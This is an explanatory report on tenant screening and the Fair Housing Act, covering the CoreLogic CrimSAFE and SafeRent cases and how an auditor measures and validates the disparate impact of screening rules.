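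The judge went further in the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Memorandum of Decision on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2020), which sent the race and national origin claims to trial. She concluded that a reasonable factfinder could find CoreLogic to be a proximate cause of the denial, meaning that the link between its conduct and the harm was direct enough for the law to hold it responsible. She wrote that the company and the landlord had acted "hand-in-glove" and could not escape liability by dividing the decision between them. The landlord's ability to override a flag did not change her conclusion, because a harm can have more than one proximate cause.

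After a ten-day trial in 2022, Bryant ruled for CoreLogic. The ruling was consistent with her 2020 decision. She had decided then only what a factfinder could conclude, and at trial she was the factfinder. The evidence had also become clearer. In 2020 the parties disagreed about whether anyone at the landlord always received the full record, but the trial showed that WinnResidential's executives had access to it.

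Bryant found that the landlord decided which records mattered, who could see them, how staff reviewed them and whether to accept the applicant. She therefore called CoreLogic's connection to the outcome "tenuous". She compared the company to a county in an earlier case that had failed to stop a municipality's discriminatory rezoning. The plaintiffs replied that the county had played no part in the rezoning, while CoreLogic checked each applicant against the landlord's rules and reported who failed.

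Some of Bryant's findings are debatable. She gave little weight to marketing that described CrimSAFE as making "decline" decisions, because much of it was old. But CoreLogic promised WinnResidential an "accept/decline leasing decision" in an August 2015 proposal, less than nine months before Mikhail's application. She also thought that no one could read "Record(s) Found" as a decision, although the phrase "disqualifying records were found" appeared elsewhere in Mikhail's report. Because she ruled that CoreLogic had not made housing unavailable, she never evaluated the plaintiffs' statistics or their proposed alternatives.

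### The arguments on appeal

The plaintiffs argued that CoreLogic was responsible if its report directly and foreseeably made housing "more difficult to obtain". Landlords paid extra for CrimSAFE's results, so they presumably meant to use them. Applicants with a clean result passed automatically, while flagged applicants had to persuade someone to make an exception. The plaintiffs also cited cases from the 1970s onward in which courts held rental agents liable for carrying out an owner's discriminatory instructions. In their view, CoreLogic did the same thing when its software applied a landlord's unlawful policy.

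The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in November 2023, supported the plaintiffs by comparing screening companies to home insurers. Courts have held that an insurer can violate the Fair Housing Act by refusing coverage because of race, since lenders will not make a loan on an uninsured house. A lender could waive that requirement, just as a landlord can ignore a screening company's flag, but that has not protected insurers from liability. The department argued that a good screening report has become a similar prerequisite for renting.

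The department accepted that CoreLogic's lack of control over the final decision was relevant, but not that it was decisive. It asked the appeals court to send the case back for evidence about how often ArtSpace departed from CrimSAFE's results, how other landlords used the product and how CoreLogic advertised it. Whatever the courts decide, an auditor can use the same kinds of evidence to measure a vendor's influence. The present administration is unlikely to press the argument again.

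### The Second Circuit's answer

On February 20, 2026, the Second Circuit rejected part of trial judge Bryant's reasoning but upheld the result. Judge Menashi, writing for a three-judge panel, held that the Fair Housing Act does not exempt any class of defendant, so Bryant should not have begun by asking whether it covered CoreLogic. Courts have applied the Act to banks, local governments, real estate agents and insurers. A screening company in the circuit therefore cannot defeat a claim merely because it is not a landlord.

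The plaintiff must still prove proximate cause as part of step one of the burden-shifting test. The panel relied on *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017), where the Supreme Court held that foreseeable harm is not enough and that there must be a "direct relation" between the conduct and the injury. The panel took this to mean that liability extends only to harm at the "first step" after the defendant's conduct. In its view, the denial came several steps after CoreLogic supplied the tool, because WinnResidential then configured it, decided who could see the records, chose the message, and denied the application.

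This also defeated the argument that a flag made housing harder to obtain. The panel reasoned that many people's actions make housing harder to obtain, and Congress did not provide a remedy against all of them. CoreLogic also did not have to remove old convictions or unproven charges from its product. The FCRA allows a company to report charges less than seven years old, and the panel held that supplying this information does not separately violate the Fair Housing Act.

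Arroyo's last argument used the "cat's paw" theory from employment law. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), biased supervisors made complaints that led an unbiased executive to fire a technician. The Supreme Court held that the executive's own judgment did not automatically break the link between the supervisors' bias and the firing. The panel answered that the theory applies when the decision-maker is a mere conduit for someone else, whereas WinnResidential had applied its own screening policy, which did not originate with CoreLogic.

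The panel's method of counting steps is open to manipulation by whoever does the counting, a concern Bryant had cited from an Illinois court in 2020. The denial was several steps away if CoreLogic's conduct was selling software, but it was the next step if the conduct was issuing an adverse report on Mikhail Arroyo, because the leasing agent reviewed nothing in between. The panel also cited the insurance cases with approval without explaining why the insurer is not too far removed when a lender decides to refuse a loan.

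A plaintiff with better facts could still win. Proximate cause is a factual finding, which appeals courts overturn only for clear error, and the panel tied its conclusion closely to the trial record. The opinion binds federal trial judges within the circuit, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it. Before relying on it, a lawyer should check for a rehearing, a Supreme Court petition and later decisions applying it.

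### Who can sue

The Second Circuit also held that the Connecticut Fair Housing Center lacked standing, meaning it had not suffered the kind of injury that lets a party sue in federal court. The center had argued that CrimSAFE frustrated its mission and forced it to spend money on investigations, training and help for applicants. Such arguments had often succeeded since *Havens Realty v. Coleman*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about a fair housing group. But in 2024, in a case about an abortion drug, the Court ruled that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by researching and opposing something it dislikes.

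The panel distinguished *Havens* because the defendant there had given false information to a group that ran a housing counseling service, directly damaging its work, while it described the Connecticut center as an advocacy and information group. The center had asked to withdraw its claims five months after oral argument, but the panel refused, saying a dismissal so late would save no one any effort.

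This ruling narrowed the case considerably, because the claim of discrimination against Black applicants depended on the center. Bryant had held that the Arroyos, who are Latino, could not bring it. In the Second Circuit, paying for a study of a landlord's screening rule will not by itself give an advocacy organization the right to sue over the results. The organization will usually need a rejected applicant from the group that the study found to be at a disadvantage.

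### Louis v. SafeRent

The Massachusetts case concerned a product that gave the vendor a larger role. In May 2022, two rental applicants, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent and Metropolitan Management Group, which Law360's *Judge Says Tenant Screening Co. Subject To Fair Housing Act* (2023) described as a Boston landlord. They sued on behalf of themselves and others like them. A local nonprofit, the Community Action Agency of Somerville, joined as a plaintiff, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023).

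SafeRent scored each applicant based partly on credit history. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent gave disproportionately low scores to Black and Hispanic applicants who used housing vouchers, and that landlords rejected these applicants as a result. The National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al* summarizes the claim as disparate impact by race and source of income under federal and Massachusetts law.

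The plaintiffs' central allegation was that SafeRent's score ignored housing vouchers. A voucher covers most of the rent, so a tenant who has one is more likely to pay in full than her credit history suggests. If the allegation was true, the flaw was in the formula, and a landlord could not have corrected it by changing a setting.

Much like CoreLogic, SafeRent argued that landlords decide on applications and that a company that only supplies a score does not make housing unavailable. The Justice Department disagreed in a statement of interest, a filing that gives the government's view in a case between other parties. It argued that the text of the Fair Housing Act and earlier cases support applying the Act to residential screening services (U.S. Department of Justice, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*).

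On July 26, 2023, Judge Angel Kelley largely denied the defendants' motions to dismiss. She held that SafeRent was subject to the Fair Housing Act and that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged disparate impact against both the vendor and the landlord. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so the plaintiffs did not yet have to prove how the score worked or how closely Metropolitan followed it. SafeRent settled in 2024, so the plaintiffs never had to prove these points against it.

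### What separates the two cases

Kelley and the Second Circuit both held that the Act can apply to a screening company, but their cases reached different stages. In the Connecticut case, Bryant had also ruled for the plaintiffs on a motion to dismiss, and they still lost at trial. *Louis* therefore does not prove that a score makes its vendor liable, though the facts alleged there were more favorable to the plaintiffs than those in Connecticut.

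| | CrimSAFE in Connecticut | SafeRent score in Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the criteria | WinnResidential, from a menu that CoreLogic designed | SafeRent chose the data and the formula; no trial established who set the minimum score |
| What the landlord received | "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to follow its own policies | A score, which the plaintiffs alleged led to denials |
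| Whether the landlord could see the underlying records | Yes, though it hid them from leasing staff | No trial examined this |
| How far the case went | Judgment for the vendor after trial, upheld on appeal | Claims against vendor and landlord survived a motion to dismiss; the vendor settled |

Whether the screening company is responsible probably depends most on who sets the criteria. The Second Circuit was willing to assume that WinnResidential's policy had an unlawful disparate impact, and CoreLogic still won because the policy was not its own. A vendor that writes the formula cannot make that argument. Access to the records mattered less in the Connecticut case than it might seem, because nobody at WinnResidential appears to have looked at Mikhail's record before the agent turned him down, and it was enough that the landlord could have looked.

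### Three arrangements an auditor may meet

If a landlord sets a vendor's filter to flag any eviction filing from the past seven years, the rule is the landlord's under the Second Circuit's opinion, and the vendor is unlikely to be liable for its effects. The vendor's liability is less certain if its menu forces the landlord into a broader rule than the landlord wants. For example, a landlord cannot flag only the tenants who lost their cases if the filter groups them with tenants who won. The panel acknowledged that CoreLogic had categorized the records, but it did not discuss the grouping of vandals with drivers.

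Suppose the vendor calculates a score, sets the minimum at 500, and reports "decline" for anyone below it. Most of the reasons that protected CoreLogic are missing, because the vendor wrote the rule and recommended the result, and the landlord may be unable to see what lowered the score. A vendor in the Second Circuit would still argue that the landlord was free to accept the applicant, which puts the denial at the second step. A plaintiff could respond that the landlord was only a conduit for the vendor's policy. Courts developed this "cat's paw" theory for intentional discrimination, so a judge would have to extend it to disparate impact. The CoreLogic panel rejected the theory on the facts without ruling out that extension.

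In the third arrangement, the landlord sets its own minimum score and rejects everyone below it without further review. Automatic reliance did not make CoreLogic liable, so it probably would not be enough to make this vendor liable. But the landlord's minimum and the vendor's formula jointly determine who gets an apartment, and evidence of how the landlord behaved could decide the case. The vendor has a much better defense if the landlord accepted 60 of the last 200 applicants who scored too low than if it accepted none, which would suggest that the landlord's freedom to make exceptions existed only in theory. This arrangement may be common, since TechEquity found that more than a third of surveyed landlords followed the report's recommendation without further review.

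The landlord can still be liable in all three. WinnResidential was solely responsible under its contract with CoreLogic for using the reports lawfully, and it paid the Arroyos. In *Louis*, the claims against Metropolitan and SafeRent both went forward. A landlord who relies on a secret formula may be in the worst position, because she could have to justify a rule she cannot explain.

### What to test in each case

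For a filter, the auditor should test the landlord's configuration, using the full grid of offenses and lookback periods for each building. The auditor also needs earlier versions of the grid, because landlords can change the settings at any time and last year's applicants may have been rejected under different ones. The auditor should also find out who could open the underlying records and what the leasing staff saw. CrimSAFE let staff record whether they had accepted or declined a flagged applicant, so a log of exceptions may already exist. CoreLogic met WinnResidential every quarter to review its results. In 2018 the filter flagged 762 searches, or 2.2 percent of applicants, which implies a total of roughly 35,000.

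An audit of a vendor's score has to test the model, because the landlord's only setting may be a minimum score. The auditor would examine which facts the model counts, how heavily it weighs each one, and whether it leaves out something important, such as a voucher. This usually requires the vendor's cooperation or a court order. If the vendor also supplied the minimum, the auditor should test it as part of the vendor's product, even if the landlord formally adopted it.

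When a landlord follows a score automatically, the auditor should test the formula and the minimum score together, then count the exceptions. Based on the Justice Department's list, the auditor should also keep sales proposals, training slides, contracts and the exact wording of the reports. These documents may determine who is responsible for a disparity, though they do not change its size. Even when the landlord sets the filter, the auditor should check which offenses the vendor includes in each category, because a landlord who entered seven years for vandalism may not know that she was also turning away people who had been in a car accident.

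## How does an auditor show that a screening rule causes a disparity?

Once an auditor knows whose rule to test, they can address the first step of the burden-shifting test by counting how many applicants in each group pass the rule, checking whether chance could explain the gap, and rerunning the same applications without the rule to see how much of the gap goes away. Whether the law holds the landlord or the vendor responsible for the result is a separate question, called proximate cause.

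### Pass rates and chance

The auditor needs a rule specific enough to run again, just as a plaintiff must identify a specific practice. "Decline anyone with a screening score below 500" is specific enough if the auditor also specifies which buildings and dates it covers, but "The landlord is strict about credit" is too vague. For example, a landlord who raised the minimum score from 500 to 550 in June applied two rules that year.

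Suppose 600 white and 400 Black people applied under the 500 rule, and 480 of the white applicants and 240 of the Black applicants passed. The pass rates are 80 percent for white applicants and 60 percent for Black applicants. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.75. With more than two groups, the auditor divides each group's pass rate by the highest group's rate.

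A gap can also arise by luck, just as ten coin tosses can produce seven heads. The usual check is the two-proportion z statistic, which divides the gap by the size of gap that luck would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying pass rate:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for all applicants, which is 0.72. The denominator is 0.029, so z is about 6.9. Analysts conventionally call a gap statistically significant when z exceeds 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. At 6.9, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The Supreme Court used a similar threshold of "two or three standard deviations" in 1977, in cases about jury selection and the hiring of teachers.

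### Why a small landlord cannot be audited alone

Suppose a smaller landlord used the same rule on 50 applicants, and 24 of 30 white and 12 of 20 Black applicants passed. The pass rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z falls to about 1.5. Luck would produce a gap this large about 12 percent of the time, or 20 percent according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better. The ratio is also unstable in a sample this small, since one more passing Black applicant would have raised it from 0.75 to 0.81.

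The sample is too small for a z of 1.5 to settle the question either way, so the result does not clear the landlord. With these pass rates and this mix of applicants, z reaches 1.96 at about 81 applicants, and an auditor who wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap needs about 166. If only one applicant in ten were Black, z would reach 1.96 at about 183 applicants. A landlord with forty apartments could take years to get that many.

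The screening company already has the applicant records an auditor needs. WinnResidential alone screened roughly 35,000 applicants with CrimSAFE in 2018, and a screening company can combine the applicants of many small landlords who use the same settings. It can also run one landlord's rule on all the applicants it has screened in the region, which shows the rule's predictable effect even if that landlord has rejected only a handful of people.

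Pooling applicants from landlords who use different rules can create a gap in pass rates that no single landlord has. For example, one landlord might accept 90 percent of each group and have 80 white and 20 Black applicants, while another accepts 50 percent of each group and has 20 white and 80 Black applicants. The combined pass rates would be 82 percent for white applicants and 58 percent for Black applicants. To avoid this, the auditor should measure the gap for each landlord and then average the results.

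### The four-fifths rule

Many auditors compare the adverse impact ratio with 0.8, a threshold that comes from employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, under which they would generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Even for employers, this was a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap could count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the numbers were small.

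The Fair Housing Act has no such threshold. When HUD (2013) issued its original disparate impact regulation, it noted that the statute does not specify a standard for proving discriminatory effects, and the regulation did not set a ratio. A rule can therefore be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85, or lawful with a ratio of 0.75 if the landlord justifies it.

In 2020, CoreLogic argued that any disparity could not be "substantial" because CrimSAFE had flagged fewer than 7 percent of rental applicants in Connecticut. The federal district court in Connecticut answered that courts in its circuit judge the size of a disparity case by case. It cited a 2014 case against the city of Boston in which the plaintiffs established a disparate impact even though the rule affected less than 1 percent of people.

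The WinnResidential figures show how poorly the four-fifths rule suits a criminal record filter. The filter flagged 762 applicants in 2018. If Black applicants made up a fifth of all applicants and all 762 of those flagged were Black, the adverse impact ratio would still be 0.89, above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

### When the measures disagree

Auditors can also express the gap as an odds ratio or a shortfall. The odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of passing. In the 1,000-applicant example, the odds are 480 to 120 (4) for white applicants and 240 to 160 (1.5) for Black applicants, so the odds ratio is 0.38. The shortfall is the number of additional Black applicants who would have passed at the white rate. Here it is 80, because 320 would have passed instead of 240. Some analysts use the overall pass rate of 72 percent as the baseline instead, which reduces the shortfall to 48, so an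 auditor should name the baseline.

These measures can rank the same rules differently. The table applies three invented rules to 600 white and 400 Black applicants.

| Rule | White and Black pass rates | Adverse impact ratio | Odds ratio | Shortfall | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening score of at least 500 | 80% and 60% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 80 | 6.9 |
| No serious criminal record | 98% and 94% | 0.96 | 0.32 | 16 | 3.3 |
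| Income of five times the rent | 15% and 10% | 0.67 | 0.63 | 20 | 2.3 |

The income rule looks worst by adverse impact ratio, the criminal record rule by odds ratio, and the score rule by shortfall. The adverse impact ratio compares pass rates, so it stays close to 1 when a rule rejects few people in either group. The criminal record rule rejects few people, but it rejects Black applicants at three times the white rate. For a rule like that, the auditor should report denial rates or the odds ratio alongside the adverse impact ratio. The odds ratio is less intuitive, and a judge could easily misread a value of 0.32 as meaning that Black applicants are a third as likely to pass.

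The disparity a score causes depends on the minimum the landlord sets. Suppose that lowering the minimum to 450 would pass 91 percent of white and 77 percent of Black applicants, while raising it to 550 would pass 63 and 40 percent, and raising it to 650 would pass 26 and 11 percent. The adverse impact ratio falls steadily from 0.85 at 450 to 0.42 at 650, but the gap in percentage points widens from 14 to 23 at 550 and then narrows to 15 at 650. An auditor who tests only the current minimum can miss what happens when the landlord changes it, so the report should plot both measures across the range of minimums that landlords choose.

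### Which population counts

Applicants are the natural group to study, but they may not include everyone the rule affects. If a landlord publishes a minimum score, some renters who fall below it will not pay the fee to apply. Suppose that 60 white and 150 Black renters saw the minimum score of 500 online and did not apply. If the auditor counted them along with the applicants, the pass rates would be 73 percent for white renters and 44 percent for Black renters, and the adverse impact ratio would fall from 0.75 to 0.60.

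In the 2020 CoreLogic ruling, Judge Bryant listed three situations in which national or state statistics can stand in for the landlord's own applicants:

- There is no reason to suppose that local people differ from the wider population. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures in a challenge to an Alabama hiring rule.
- The rule discourages people who know they would fail it from applying.
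- Data on actual applicants are unavailable. Bryant added that defendants cannot protect themselves by failing to record applicants' race.

She also relied on a 2018 Fourth Circuit case about a Virginia mobile home park that required proof of legal immigration status. The plaintiffs alleged that 36.4 percent of the state's Latino population was undocumented, compared with 3.6 percent of everyone else. Those figures were enough for their claim to proceed, even though they described Virginia's residents and not the park's applicants.

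Other courts have been stricter. In a 2010 case about New York City's public housing, the Second Circuit rejected a claim on behalf of Hasidic Jews because the plaintiffs had not shown what share of the roughly 80,000 annual applicants was Hasidic. Bryant distinguished that case partly because the CoreLogic plaintiffs had explained how the practice caused the disparity. An auditor should therefore use data on actual applicants when available, and add likely applicants when the rule is public enough to deter people from applying. National figures are a fallback, and they are more persuasive when narrowed to renters in the right area and income range.

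### The statistics in the CoreLogic case

Criminal records gave CoreLogic the race of about 80 percent of the applicants it had matched to a record, but it had no race data on applicants without a match. It could count how many flagged applicants were Black but not how many Black people had applied, so it could not calculate a pass rate for Black applicants.

The plaintiffs used public data instead. They showed that Black Americans were more than four times as likely as white Americans to have spent time in jail or prison, and Latinos two and a half times as likely. In Connecticut in 2016, Black people made up 29.9 percent of arrestees but 10.6 percent of the population. Bryant also took notice of federal figures for the end of 2015, which show that the choice of record matters:

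| People held per 100,000 adults, end of 2015 | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local jails | 169 | 174 | 607 |
| Prison sentences of more than a year | 312 | 820 | 1,745 |

The Black rate is far higher than the white rate in both rows. The Latino rate is 2.6 times the white rate for prison but only 3 percent higher for jail. Mikhail Arroyo is Latino, and his record was a pending charge. Jails mostly hold people awaiting trial, so the jail figures are probably more relevant to a rule about charges, and they give his claim little support. Arrest data could have helped, but Connecticut did not record arrestees' ethnicity. The plaintiffs cited federal drug arrests, 42 percent of which involved Latinos in 2014, but these are a small and unusual share of all arrests.

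CoreLogic objected that statewide figures did not describe people seeking affordable apartments in cities, noting that Hartford was 38 percent Black and Willimantic 7 percent. Bryant replied that the size of a city's Black population does not show whether its Black residents are arrested at a higher rate than its white residents. The plaintiffs had also shown that the gap in incarceration persisted at every income level. She concluded that a reasonable factfinder could side with either party and sent the question to trial.

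Neither the trial court nor the appeals court decided whether CrimSAFE had a disparate impact. The U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut decided the case in 2023 on CoreLogic's role in the denial, and the appeals court later did the same. The 2020 ruling is still useful for understanding which statistics a court may consider.

The case concerned only criminal records, so it included no comparable figures for credit scores or eviction filings. Racial gaps in these records are harder to measure because credit files and eviction cases do not normally state a person's race. The auditor has to estimate it, as she does for the applicants.

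### Estimating race from a name and an address

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial or ethnic group. It starts from the Census Bureau's table of how people with a given surname describe themselves, then adjusts for where the person lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula:

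P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

The left side is the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. On the right, P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the group's national population that lives in that area. The denominator adds up the product of these two shares over every group r′, so that the probabilities sum to one.

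Suppose 70 percent of people with an applicant's surname are white and 30 percent are Black, ignoring other groups. Her neighborhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 white Americans and 5 in every 100,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the neighborhood rate gives 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 for white and 0.30 × 5 = 1.50 for Black. Dividing 1.50 by the total of 2.20 gives a 68 percent probability that she is Black. If she moved to a suburb with 3 in every 100,000 white Americans and 0.5 in every 100,000 Black Americans, the probability would fall to 7 percent, although her surname and race would be the same.

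The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues note that this assumption often fails, such as when relatives with the same surname live near each other. The surname table also covers only names that appear at least 100 times in the census, according to Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) in *ℓBISG*, so the estimate for anyone with a rarer name uses only the address.

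### How large the errors are

BISG's errors fall unevenly across racial groups, so its overall error rate can be misleading. *STRATA* (2025), a paper proposing a rival method, reports that rate as 15.1 percent on Florida voter records. Xin and colleagues tested a version of BISG that adds first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, assigning each voter to the most likely group. It labeled 81 percent of the voters correctly but labeled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters, nearly a third, as white.

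According to *STRATA*, members of minority groups in affluent neighborhoods are especially likely to be misread as white. This matters for rental audits because these applicants may also have stronger credit. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) notes that the method reportedly also works less well for younger people. Renters tend to be younger than homeowners.

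Assigning each person to one racial group adds a bias that a larger sample does not remove. Chasalow and colleagues prove this for two groups, assuming that people of the same race in the same area have the same chance of the outcome whatever their name. The measured gap then equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b), where a is the share of people labeled white who are Black and b is the share of people labeled Black who are white.

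In the 1,000-applicant example, suppose 15 percent of the applicants labeled white are Black and 25 percent of those labeled Black are white. The group labeled white then passes at 77 percent and the group labeled Black at 65 percent. The measured gap is 12 points instead of 20, and the adverse impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, the landlord would now seem to comply, but only because some applicants were mislabeled.

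An auditor can instead keep the probabilities, counting the applicant above as 0.68 of a Black applicant and 0.32 of a white one in the pass rates. Chasalow and colleagues compared the two approaches by estimating the racial makeup of Florida's registered voters. Assigning each voter a single race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8.

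But estimating a population's racial makeup more accurately does not guarantee a good estimate of the gap between groups. *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?* (Greenwald, Howell and colleagues, 2024) found that BISG errors shrank the measured racial gap in small business loan approval rates by 43 percent. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) explains that this result came from weighting applicants by their estimated race probabilities, not from assigning each applicant a single race, and that the measured gap was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 using a measure based on applicants' photographs. The photographs are also a proxy for race, so the 2.3-point gap is itself an estimate.

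Errors in estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues linked their voters to average car insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and gender. Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters when race was self-reported, and $3.42 higher when it was estimated. Mislabeling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71, but both the errors and the premiums varied with the racial makeup of neighborhoods. Rental screening is probably less exposed to this problem, because credit and court records belong to individuals and not ZIP codes, but the data cannot rule it out.

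An auditor who must rely on BISG should therefore avoid assigning each applicant a single race and should report the gap as a range. The best protection is to ask a sample of applicants for their race and measure the errors in their BISG estimates. Another option is a statistical correction such as BIRDiE, which Chasalow and colleagues recommend. It assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place. Tenant screening may violate that assumption, because software that matches court records by name can produce more false matches for people with common surnames.

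### Removing one rule or input

In the example so far, the 500 minimum is the landlord's only rule. Most landlords apply several overlapping rules, so the auditor has to rerun the same applications with one rule switched off at a time.

Suppose the landlord in the 1,000-applicant example rejects people for a low score, an eviction filing or a criminal record, and the three rules together produce the pass rates of 80 and 60 percent.

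| Rules switched off | White pass rate | Black pass rate | Gap in points | Reduction in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% | 20 | – |
| Criminal record | 80.5% | 61.5% | 19 | 1 |
| Eviction filing | 82% | 68% | 14 | 6 |
| Minimum score | 88% | 75% | 13 | 7 |
| Eviction filing and minimum score | 96.7% | 95.5% | 1.2 | 18.8 |

Removing the eviction and score rules one at a time narrows the gap by a total of 13 points, but removing both at once narrows it by almost 19, because applicants who fail both rules are still rejected when only one is removed. An auditor who reports only the single removals will understate the rules' joint effect, and a defendant could use those small numbers to argue that no particular rule is to blame. Testing every combination of rules avoids this problem, and three rules have only eight combinations.

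There are two ways to remove an input from a score. The auditor can hold the formula fixed and give every applicant the same neutral value for the input, such as number of past evictions. This bears on causation because it shows what the input does in the score the landlord is using now. Alternatively, the vendor can rebuild the model without the input as part of the search for a less discriminatory rule. The new model may put more weight on related facts, such as unpaid debts to landlords, and reproduce much of the disparity.

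Lenders have long reviewed model inputs one by one. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors about how financial institutions test their models. Teams first read through the inputs for protected characteristics and for facts with no intuitive link to creditworthiness, then looked for inputs that correlate strongly with a protected characteristic. This review was meant to prevent disparate treatment. It can't replace a removal test, because an input may correlate strongly with race and still carry too little weight to change many decisions. Black and colleagues found that lenders test mainly because regulators can examine them without waiting for a complaint. Tenant screening has no equivalent system of examinations.

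### Controls that hide the effect

Controlling for credit history can erase the disparity that a disparate impact audit is meant to measure. A landlord faced with a 20-point gap will often reply that the groups differ in credit history and that a fair comparison would control for it. An analyst could do that with a regression, a statistical method that compares applicants who are alike on the chosen facts. But if the software passes everyone who scores at least 500, white and Black applicants with the same score always get the same result. Controlling for the score therefore reduces the gap to zero, no matter how many more Black applicants the rule turns away.

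Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that if a model does not use race, an audit that adjusts for every variable in the model will correctly find that race had no direct effect on its decisions. This tests for disparate treatment, not disparate impact, and would suit a case where a leasing agent is suspected of waiving the minimum score for white applicants. Adjusting for only some of the variables is also unreliable, because the omitted ones can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

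Coots and colleagues also warn against reading too much into an adverse impact ratio, since a low approval rate may reflect real differences in risk. This is a fair warning about whether a rule is justified, the second step of the test, but differences in risk do not change whether the rule causes a disparity.

Proper controls are facts that affect acceptance but have nothing to do with the rule under test, such as the building, the month, the size of the apartment and whether the application was complete. Improper controls include facts that feed into the rule and close stand-ins for race, such as the applicant's previous ZIP code. The choice of controls can change the measured gap. In the insurance data, Xin and colleagues found a gap of $2.55 a month between Black and white voters, using self-reported race and controls for age and gender. Adding the income, poverty and unemployment rates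 of each ZIP code cut it to $1.74.

Federally assisted housing must turn away registered sex offenders and some people recently evicted for drug activity. An auditor should count these applicants separately instead of attributing their rejections to the landlord's own rule.

Income is the hardest control to judge. Controlling for it is plainly improper when the audit concerns an income requirement. An eviction filter does not use income as an input, but low income leads to missed rent and then to eviction filings, so controlling for income would remove part of the filter's effect. The auditor can reasonably limit the applicant pool to people who meet the landlord's income requirement, because someone who could not have afforded the apartment did not lose it to the eviction filter. The auditor can then compare pass rates within that pool without adjusting further for income.

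## Do credit, eviction and criminal records predict how a tenancy will go?

To justify a screening rule at the second step of the burden-shifting test, the defendant needs evidence that applicants who fail the rule would make worse tenants than those who pass, but such evidence is limited. The largest study of criminal records linked recent felonies and a few types of offense to a moderately higher risk, and found little or no added risk from most old records. HUD said in 2024 that it knew of no study showing that credit scores predict a successful tenancy. Researchers have studied the harm eviction filings do to tenants more closely than what the filings predict.

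### What a validation study has to measure

A validation study compares a rule's predictions with what tenants later did. HUD advised companies to test their models against past behavior, retest them over time and check that error rates are similar across demographic groups. HUD's regulation sets no minimum accuracy, so the auditor has to report how well the rule predicts and let the court decide whether that is enough.

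Eviction is a poor outcome for testing whether these records predict how a tenancy will go, because it depends on the landlord's decision as well as the tenant's conduct. The Becker Friedman Institute's research summary *Nonpayment and Eviction in the Rental Housing Market* (2024) reports that landlords often tolerate several months of missed rent before they go to court. If landlords file for eviction sooner against Black tenants than against white tenants who owe the same amount, a score trained to predict evictions will reproduce that difference. Owing two months' rent is a better outcome. A study also needs a time window, such as the first year, because a tenant who stays for five years has more chances to miss a payment than one who leaves after one.

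Suppose a landlord admits 1,000 applicants without looking at their screening scores, then records who falls two months behind within a year.

| Group and score | Tenants | Fell two months behind | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 500 or more | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| White, below 500 | 120 | 36 | 30% |
| Black, 500 or more | 240 | 24 | 10% |
| Black, below 500 | 160 | 20 | 12.5% |

Overall, 20 percent of tenants who scored below 500 fell behind on rent, twice the rate of everyone else. The gap was much larger among white tenants than Black tenants, for whom it was small enough to be due to chance. A minimum score of 500 would have turned away 140 Black tenants who kept up with the rent and 20 who did not.

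The auditor should then ask what the score adds to a simpler rule. Suppose that 100 of the 280 low scorers owed money to a previous landlord, and 40 of those 100 fell behind. Among the other 180, only 16 fell behind, or 9 percent, slightly below the rate for people who passed. In that case, the score would have added no useful prediction beyond a check for rental debt.

### The missing outcomes of rejected applicants

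Few landlords have data like these, because they never learn how the people they rejected would have behaved as tenants. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If the landlord had applied the 500 minimum from the start, she would know that 72 of her 720 tenants fell behind, but not how many of the 280 rejected applicants would have. Her records would be the same whether that number was 56, which would make the rejected applicants twice as risky as her tenants, or 28, which would make the rule useless.

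A landlord who accepts a few low scorers still can't tell how the ones she rejected would have done. Suppose she accepted 40 low scorers who had a cosigner, and four of them fell behind on rent. That 10 percent rate matches the rate for her other tenants, but she chose those 40 because they looked safer than other low scorers, so the rate among those she rejected might have been higher.

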